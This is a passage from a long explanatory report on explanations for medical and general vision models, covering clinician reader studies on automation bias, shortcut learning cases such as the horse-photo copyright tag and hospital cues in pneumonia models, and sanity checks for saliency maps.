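| Explanation | Encouraged in the US, interpretable output required in the EU from August 2028 | Expected for engineers and users, according to need | No duty among those that Sidley and NHTSA list |

Part of the difference comes from what each regulator can measure. Hospitals hold large archives of scans with known diagnoses, so a manufacturer can estimate the accuracy of an X-ray model before anyone uses it. Those estimates may not hold at another hospital or on a new scanner. American monitoring is a weak safeguard against this because it depends largely on someone noticing a malfunction or an injury. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices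 in actual use.

Aviation regulators cannot wait for accidents to reveal a fault, and their safety targets are too strict to confirm by testing the network. EASA therefore has a stronger reason than the FDA does to examine how a developer chose its data and what the network learned from them. Car makers can gather evidence much faster once their vehicles are on the road, but some of it will come from crashes.

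The regulators also have different users in mind. A radiologist can compare a program's result with the scan, and a pilot can compare an outline with the runway, so both could use an explanation in time to overrule the system. A driverless car has nobody on board to do this, so any explanation of its network would have to help the engineers before release or the investigators after a crash.

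## Do explanations help the people who must oversee a vision model?

A doctor who oversees a vision model must accept its answer when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act rests on the assumption that people who can interpret the output will do both. But if explanations only make doctors agree with the model more often, doctors using an accurate model will score higher on average but catch fewer of its mistakes. Experiments on oversight therefore need to include wrong answers from the model, and some don't. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but tested only correct advice.

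### A biased model and its heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested oversight by giving clinicians a model designed to fail. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

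Two of the cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a biased one. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-ray.

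Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0 per cent of the diagnoses right. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Heatmaps may have reduced the loss by about two points, but this could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

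The heatmaps contained evidence of the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw bone highlighted instead of lung had a good reason to reject the prediction. But nearly 67 per cent of the participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so many may not have known how to interpret a strange heatmap.

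The result is not conclusive. Each clinician saw only three biased cases in an online survey, and at the top of the confidence interval the heatmaps would have undone more than half of the harm. Still, the heatmaps did not clearly help, even though the fault was large and visible, which made this a favourable test for them.

### Why doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias can be strong even without an explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but wrong advice still misled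 many of the people a hospital would choose as overseers.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) examined whether time pressure worsens automation bias. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. The automation bias rate was 7 per cent, counting correct first estimates that participants abandoned because of wrong AI advice. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the effect more severe. Overall, the experts still did better with AI than without it.

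Explanations can add to the problem by leading people to accept advice more quickly. In an experiment that the Radiological Society of North America publicised in 2024, Paul Yi, Chien-Ming Huang and colleagues gave 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, eight chest X-rays each. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly supported the advice. Others could compare the X-ray with a typical training image of the suggested disease.

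When the advice was right, physicians with boxes were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, and those with comparison images 85.3 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also accepted the advice more readily and spent less time on it, whether it was right or wrong. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, average accuracy was higher with boxes (about 75.5 per cent, against 70.5 with comparison images), but there is no sign that the boxes helped anyone reject bad advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether either kind was better than none.

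### When a wrong answer looks well explained

A heatmap marks only a location, so a correct diagnosis of pneumonia and a mistaken one may both produce a red patch over the lower left lung. The location looks plausible to the doctor in both cases and reveals little about which diagnosis to reject.

How much she can learn depends on how often wrong answers come with convincing explanations. Suppose that a model is right 70 per cent of the time, and that 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones come with an explanation that convinces her. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a convincingly explained answer is right is

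$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.76$$

A convincing explanation should raise her confidence only from 70 to 76 per cent. If the explanation failed to convince her, the answer would still be right 54 per cent of the time, so a poor explanation alone would not justify overruling the model. If only 20 per cent of wrong answers came with convincing explanations, an answer would be right 90 per cent of the time when the explanation convinced her and 37 per cent of the time when it didn't, and she could use the explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones.

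Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, looked for this effect in 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's answer alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 70 per cent of the time. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7.

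Factually correct explanations helped participants when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong. In one case the model wrongly diagnosed bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, and a highly rated explanation led participants to agree. In another it wrongly diagnosed a partly collapsed lung, and a poor explanation helped them notice the mistake. Poor explanations also led participants to doubt a correct diagnosis. Factually correct explanations therefore help an overseer only if they tend to accompany correct answers.

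Checking whether a heatmap highlights what an expert would look at does not establish whether it helps people oversee the model. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps from several kinds of network with eye-tracking records, including records for chest X-rays. A close match would make a heatmap look sensible to a radiologist, but the comparison did not measure whether readers make better decisions with such heatmaps. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, sensible-looking heatmaps misled people when the diagnosis was wrong.

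### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments do find a benefit. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of specialists in three of them. The dermatologists' figures are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease.

| Readers and task | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, 25 brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
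| 76 dermatologists, 16 skin images each | Not reported | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| 6 ophthalmologists, 60 retinal photographs per condition | 61.1 | 75.8 | 78.6 |

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that a model's prediction significantly improved neurosurgeons' accuracy, but adding a heatmap brought no further significant gain.

The dermatologists benefited more clearly. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a model trained on features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Its explanations named one of these features and marked where it was in the image. The accuracy gain of 2.8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per 16 images. Accuracy rose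 for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

Part of that gain may come from the dermatologists seeing the images twice, first with plain AI and then with explanations. The researchers think this is unlikely to matter much because doctors remember medical images poorly. They also found no significant difference between the two phases in cases where the model was wrong. In an earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. That version of the AI displayed every explanation it produced, while the newer one displayed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

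The ophthalmologists gained mostly in speed. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network that scores small patches of a retinal photograph for signs of diabetic retinopathy and averages the scores. Because the network computes its output from these scores, a map of them accurately shows where its evidence lies. The ophthalmologists saw boxes around up to twelve patches with the highest scores. Their average time per image fell from 15.9 seconds with AI but no boxes to 11.7 seconds with boxes.

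For mild disease, the hardest to spot, accuracy rose from 48.3 per cent without AI to 61.7 with plain AI and 73.3 with boxes, though the gain from adding boxes could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, the researchers detected no effect on accuracy, but the doctors still decided faster with boxes than with plain AI. This is better than being misled, but the evidence comes from six doctors, three of whom were also authors, and 15 wrong answers per condition.

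The benefit may also depend on the doctor's expertise. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice significantly improved how internal and emergency medicine doctors read chest X-rays. Radiologists became more confident, but their small gain in accuracy was not significant. Much of the other evidence is weak. The systematic review rated only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of the total, as having a low risk of bias. One of these surveyed 97 clinicians, who found Grad-CAM heatmaps easy to understand and trustworthy, but it did not test whether the heatmaps improved their diagnoses.

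### The argument that explanations give false hope

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued against relying on explanations for individual medical decisions. A doctor needs to know whether the model is right about her patient. A heatmap marks a region of the image but doesn't show which feature in it the model used, so she has to guess, and she will probably assume it was the one she would have used herself. She also cannot check at the bedside whether the heatmap is faithful to the model. For both reasons, she cannot use the explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction.

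They conclude that developers and hospitals should focus on validation, meaning thorough tests of the model on patients from the hospital where it was developed and from other hospitals. They also warn regulators against making explanations a condition for clinical use. London's comparison with aspirin supports a similar conclusion, but their argument is more specific because it concerns what a doctor can infer from one explanation. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a 2021 article in which Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

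In a 2020 talk, Ghassemi supported her case with an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when the model was a black box. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

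The later experiments mostly support her doubts about individual decisions, but validation solves only part of the problem. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a doctor with 100 patients should expect ten wrong answers but won't know which ones. Separate results for different groups of patients would help. Comparing errors above and below the age of 80 would expose the flaw in Jabbour's pneumonia model, but someone must first think to compare ages.

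### Better explanations, trained users or auditors

People who still want explanations can argue that doctors need a better form of explanation than heatmaps, that doctors need training, or that explanations should go to auditors instead. Experiments with clinicians directly support only the first argument, and that support is limited.

Written explanations may work worse than images when used alone, although Jabbour and colleagues suggested they might work better. Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations made participants rely on the model too much, perhaps because fluent language makes a system seem more human. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation they tested. The dermatology model also combined words with a marked region, which gives some support to explaining both where and why.

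Explanations can also consist of examples. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, explained a model's diagnoses of collapsed lungs with images chosen to best teach a person how the model decides. Medical experts who saw these explanations could predict the model's diagnoses, and they certified correct diagnoses more often than wrong ones. Oversight requires this kind of judgment, although certifying a model's answer is a different task from diagnosing a patient.

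Counterfactual explanations that use altered images have weaker support. The systematic review describes an experiment with 118 people in which these explanations led to greater understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap, but the participants were not medical experts.

Most of Jabbour's participants did not know about systematic bias, so training is a sensible response. But she and her colleagues did not compare trained and untrained clinicians, so their experiment cannot show that training would have helped. Feedback might be a useful part of training. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes earlier research in which two common attribution methods made a model easier to interpret without significantly improving trust or performance. Those researchers emphasised telling users how their decisions had turned out. For a radiologist,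 this could mean regularly reviewing cases in which she had accepted a wrong answer.

Ghassemi herself supports giving explanations to auditors. An auditor has more time than a doctor with a waiting patient and can compare many cases. A single heatmap that highlights the bones might be an oddity, but the same pattern in most patients over 80 would suggest a fault in the model. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the inputs that contributed most to right and wrong predictions, but warns that the two sets may overlap. Reader studies with doctors test decisions about single patients, so they cannot show whether auditors would do better. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people search a model for faults.

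## Have explanations exposed vision models that were right for the wrong reasons?

Suppose that a hospital's mark appears on 95 per cent of the X-rays that show a disease and on 5 per cent of those that do not. A model that ignores the lungs and reports the disease whenever it finds the mark will be right about 95 of every 100 sick patients and 95 of every 100 healthy ones. On a balanced test set, its accuracy is 95 per cent. At a second hospital, let the mark appear on a share $p$ of the images in both groups. The model is now right about a share $p$ of the sick patients and $1-p$ of the healthy ones, so its accuracy is

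$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = 0.5$$

whatever the value of $p$. It does no better than a coin toss.

An ordinary test does not reveal this, because developers usually take their test images from the same source as their training images, as Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. A rival model that reads the lungs and is right 90 per cent of the time at both hospitals would even score lower than this one at the first hospital. The 200 test images do contain evidence of the problem, since they include five sick patients without the mark and five healthy ones with it, and the model gets all ten wrong. But a developer has to think of the mark before she can sort the images that way, and an explanation might give her the idea. Testing the model on images from another hospital would show her that something is wrong without identifying the mark as the cause.

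Researchers often call this kind of fault a Clever Hans effect. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. Hans failed when he could not see a face, so people could expose the fault by changing the test conditions, without knowing anything about his brain. For vision models, too, it matters whether researchers discovered the fault through an explanation or used the explanation to confirm a suspicion that a test had already raised.

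### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

The best-known discovery by heatmap also concerns horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The older model computed hand-designed descriptions of small image regions, summarised their statistics in a Fisher vector and applied a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a score for how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the others) of 80.5 per cent for the older model and 81.6 per cent for the network.

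The researchers explained both models' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the class score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The resulting heatmaps marked the horse and rider for the network, but for the older model they marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag from the same horse-themed website. When the researchers erased the tag from one such picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse. Erasing the tag hardly affected the network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the picture as a horse.

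Here the explanation exposed a tag that appeared in both the training and test images, and that nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark. Comparing the two models' scores would have drawn attention to other categories, such as birds, dogs and sheep, where the scores differed most. However, a tag in a corner, like a hospital's mark on an X-ray, is about the easiest shortcut for a heatmap to reveal. Fel concludes in his thesis that attribution maps can identify biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones.

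The deep network also had a fault, which people missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories. Lapuschkin and his co-authors found it with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. They shrank each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid, linked it to the most similar heatmaps, and looked for separate groups. The older model's horse pictures formed four groups: one for horse and rider, one for hurdles, one for the tag in upright pictures, and one for the tag in wide pictures. For the deep network's aeroplane pictures, one small group had its highest scores along the top and bottom borders.

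The software had added those borders to make the photographs square, as the network required. It filled the gap by repeating the pixels at the edge, which for an aeroplane in flight produces a plain blue strip. When the researchers tried other fillings, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. Sky-blue strips also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without any aeroplane. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, so this was a milder fault than the older model's. Still, the case is a warning about manual inspection, because experts had looked at the heatmaps and seen nothing wrong. Comparing many heatmaps at once revealed the pattern.

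### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the explanation method LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME hides different combinations of image regions, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results to estimate how much each region contributed. The researchers deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier, a simple model using features from a pretrained network, learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf.

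They then showed 27 graduate students ten of the model's predictions. Eight were correct, but the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment is evidence that explanations help people recognise a shortcut, but it doesn't show that LIME found one nobody knew about. The students already had a clue before they saw the explanations, because both mistakes involved the background. They also answered twice and there was no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time.

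Later authors often leave out that the fault was planted. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, for instance, Murtaza (2026) presents it as a problem the researchers ran into. Murtaza also retells the story of a military classifier that seemed to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. That story has circulated for decades in several versions, and people who have looked for the original experiment have not found it. Neither story should count as a case of an explanation uncovering an unknown fault.

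### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

The hospital mark in the opening example resembles a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used a third collection, from Indiana, only for testing, which brought the total to 158,323 images. Doctors had reported signs of pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1 per cent of the NIH and Indiana images.

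They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing at random scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The drop in Indiana raised the suspicion, and the results from the two original hospitals supported it. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images and 0.733 on the NIH images. It did much better on the mixed test set because knowing the hospital helps there. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. At the overall rates, Mount Sinai would supply about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set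 and about 20 per cent of the other images. When a rule sorts patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of cases it catches and the share of other patients it clears, which here is $(0.92+0.80)/2 = 0.86$.

To test whether the networks used the difference, Zech and his co-authors built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent but varied each hospital's share of the cases.

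| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new images from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and, broadly, the worse they did on those from Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. But even without a heatmap, the pattern at the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a cue.

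The researchers made heatmaps afterwards, for a different network that they had trained to name the hospital. It identified 99.95 per cent of the NIH images correctly. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided the image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty. The cue was nearly everywhere, perhaps in the way each hospital processed or compressed its images, and a developer cannot tell what to fix from a heatmap that lights up nearly everywhere.

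A network could distinguish images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without a single error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. This gave the network another clue, which the researchers missed until they looked through the images themselves.

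Zech also examined heatmaps of the pneumonia predictions in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* In one case, the network ranked a patient's risk above that of 88 per cent of the data set, which was reasonable, but the heatmap showed the suspicious area in the upper right lung as evidence against pneumonia. A radiologist might have noticed something odd without any outside data, but in this research the test on outside data came first.

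### COVID-19 models and the limits of an outside test

Many COVID-19 models developed early in the pandemic were suspect because their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on data combined in the same way. The AUC was close to 1 on new images from the same sources but fell below 0.8 on images from other sources.

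Their heatmaps highlighted left and right markers and other regions outside the lungs. The researchers also trained a generative network to make X-rays of uninfected patients look infected, and the reverse. The generated images differed from the originals in the markers and lettering as well as in the lungs. Editing such features by hand changed the networks' predictions, which is stronger evidence than a heatmap that the networks relied on them. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature salience* that a feature can attract high attribution scores because it is conspicuous, as a bright marker is.

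The outside test showed that something was wrong, and the explanations then identified which cues mattered. But DeGrave and his co-authors argue that an outside test is not enough, because some shortcuts work in other hospitals too. If the mark in the opening example also appeared on 95 per cent of positive and 5 per cent of negative images at the second hospital, the model would score 95 per cent there as well.

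Zech and colleagues describe how medical practice could lead a network to learn a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube appears in many X-rays of the condition. A network that detects the tube may score well at many hospitals, yet miss a collapsed lung in a patient who arrives at an emergency department without one. A heatmap that highlights the tube could expose this fault, while another average score would not. A separate test on untreated patients could also expose it, but only if someone thought to run one.

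Sometimes a developer can find a shortcut with neither an explanation nor outside data. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, hid parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. Networks trained on a large Spanish collection of X-rays still did better than chance with the lungs hidden, so other parts of the picture must have carried information about the diagnosis. This method needs only an outline of the organ that should matter, and it catches both diffuse and compact cues, though it doesn't reveal what they are.

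Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that researchers at Dartmouth Health trained a small residual network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. According to ZME Science, its accuracy was 63 per cent for beans and 73 per cent for beer. Knee anatomy does not record what a patient eats or drinks, so these results exposed a shortcut without identifying its source. An X-ray may well reflect a patient's sex, age or hospital, and any of these could be related to diet.

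### Counterfactual images for skin-lesion classifiers

Dermatologists had good reason to worry about shortcuts before anyone audited their classifiers with generated images. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* mentions a network for identifying malignant skin lesions that relied on a ruler in the picture. A heatmap can mark the edges of a ruler, but it is a poor way to examine cues such as colour and texture, which can cover a whole photograph. If a classifier rates a lesion as more dangerous because the lighting makes the whole photograph slightly pinker, a heatmap can only highlight the whole image.

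DeGrave, Lee and three co-authors dealt with this in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, which first appeared in 2023. They examined five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions resembling it, including smartphone apps and the winner of a public competition. For each one, they trained a generative network to change a photograph until the classifier's answer changed. Somewhat simplified, a generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and a target score $c$ and produces $x' = G(x,c)$. Training adjusts it to reduce

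$$L_{\text{real}}(x') + \lambda_1\,|f(x') - c| + \lambda_2\,\|G(x', f(x)) - x\|$$

where $f$ is the classifier. The first term is large if a second network can tell the result from a real photograph. The second ensures that the classifier gives it the target score. The third requires the generator to recover the original when it reverses the change, so that it does not simply draw a different patient. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them.

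The first term requires the generator to produce realistic photographs, so it tends to make visible changes rather than the invisible pixel changes that make many counterfactual images useless. Murtaza, who trained a similar generator on tuberculosis X-rays and brain scans, criticises older methods for pasting a square from one image into another, which produces pictures that no scanner could have taken. Wan and colleagues consider counterfactual methods particularly suitable for black-box models because they work by supplying alternative inputs. The auditor needs many scores, and this version also needs gradients for training, but she does not have to interpret any weights.

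The researchers showed the pairs of images to two dermatologists, who described what had changed and judged whether it mattered medically. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as darker or uneven pigment in the lesion, but they also reacted to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A doctor comparing two versions of the same mole can immediately recognise a warmer colour balance and tell that it comes from the camera or the lighting, not the disease.

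The audit produced specific findings, which a fall in accuracy on outside data would not have done, although people already suspected that skin classifiers used shortcuts. But it relied on dermatologists to judge which change in an image moved the score, and they cannot tell from one pair of images if the generator changes the colour and the pigment together. A classifier can also react to colour balance without making many mistakes because of it. Measuring how many it makes still requires varying the colour of real photographs and counting the wrong answers.

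### Spurious features in ImageNet and in pretrained models

For general photographs, researchers have searched whole benchmarks for shortcuts. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) took 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and selected the five internal features of a network that counted most towards each class. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each feature most strongly, used heatmaps to highlight the relevant part, and asked whether that part belonged to the object. The workers classified 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, meaning that the highlighted part was something else, such as the background. Relying on such a feature is not always a fault, because water, for example, is reasonable evidence for a boat as long as it is not the only evidence.

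Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for harmful spurious features in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). They divided the network's activations for a class into components, inspected pictures of each, and picked out those that did not show the object. Then they collected new photographs that contained only the suspicious feature. A picture of a red feeder with no bird could make a network answer "hummingbird", and graffiti could make it answer "freight car". Their collection covers 100 such features with 75 images each, and anyone can test another classifier on it. As with the horse tag, explanations revealed the flaws and tests on new images then confirmed them, but on a much larger scale.

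Many developers now start from a large pretrained model and train only a small classifier on its outputs, so a shortcut in the large model can affect every product built on it. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in models including PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP adapted to medical images. CLIP models learn from pictures paired with captions and produce no diagnosis to explain, so the researchers explained why PubMedCLIP represented two images as similar. They did this by scoring how much pairs of image regions jointly contributed to the similarity.

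For chest X-rays, the pairs included written annotations on the two images. A COVID-19 classifier that used the model's outputs had the same weakness and did worse for some groups of images than its overall accuracy suggested. The X-rays came from the kind of mixed sources that DeGrave and his co-authors had criticised four years earlier, so a careful developer had reason to suspect the data. The explanation also showed that the fault was present in the pretrained representation before anyone trained a classifier to diagnose COVID-19.

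In *From What to How* (2025), Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues looked for flaws in several versions of CLIP without a specific flaw in mind. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then estimated how much each feature influenced a prediction and how well its meaning matched the class. A feature with a strong influence but a poor match is worth a closer look. They found hundreds of surprising features, some linked to words with two meanings, others to lettering in the image or peculiarities of the data. In an experiment on skin lesions, they also found that a small classifier trained on CLIP's outputs could amplify hidden shortcuts. Classifying images by comparing them with a written description was less prone to this, so developers may be able to avoid some inherited shortcuts by changing how they use the model.

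## How reliable are explanations at finding faults nobody suspected?

The tag on the horse pictures shows that a heatmap can reveal an unsuspected fault, but not how often this happens. Researchers publish the shortcuts that their explanations uncover, and nobody knows how many others they missed. To measure how often explanations succeed, researchers plant a known fault in a model and test whether a method or a person finds it.

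Researchers must also test an explanation method on sound models. Suppose that 10 of 100 models rely on a hidden shortcut, and that a method flags 80 per cent of the faulty models and 40 per cent of the sound ones. It then flags 8 faulty models and 36 sound ones, so fewer than one in five of the flagged models is faulty.

### Does a heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap cannot reveal a fault in what a network has learned if it would look the same for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

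1. Compute the heatmap of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

A method passes if its heatmaps change substantially as the network loses what it learned. The researchers also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

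The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together to get the sharper pictures that Selvaraju and colleagues recommended. The failing maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

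Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. On a picture of a bird, the outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. This happens because dark pixels have values near 0, so their products stay near 0 whatever the weights are. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, and gradients of 0.5, −0.3, 0.9 and −0.7. The products are 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.56. If random weights change the gradients to −0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, the products become 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.48. Both nonzero products have changed sign, but a heatmap that ignores signs still highlights the same two pixels.

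### A dispute about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task influenced the results. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps even if the method works properly. They built tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The plain gradient passed too, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

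Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. First, a map of pure noise scores very well because one noise pattern never resembles the next, and this favours gradient maps, which are noisy. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. Suppose two groups contain equally many activations, but those in one group are three times as strong. If the stronger group contributes positively to a unit's output, the weaker group outweighs it in only about one random draw of the weights in ten. Regions with high activations therefore tend to remain important, and a faithful map should still show them. In a residual network, randomising a single layer may hardly change the output, because the connections that skip the layer still carry the signal.

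Binder and colleagues also compared the methods using an occlusion test, which replaces the regions that a map marks as most important with blurred copies and records how far the class score falls. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the horse discovery, clearly outperformed the plain gradient. Several of these researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the mathematics of their point about noise.

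Occlusion tests can also mislead, since the score may fall simply because a partly blurred image is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by retraining the network after each removal, but the test then examines a different network from the one in use. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should change when the model does, but they recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the model, not to rank methods that pass. An auditor therefore learns little from a pass about whether a method will find a shortcut.

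### Four kinds of planted fault

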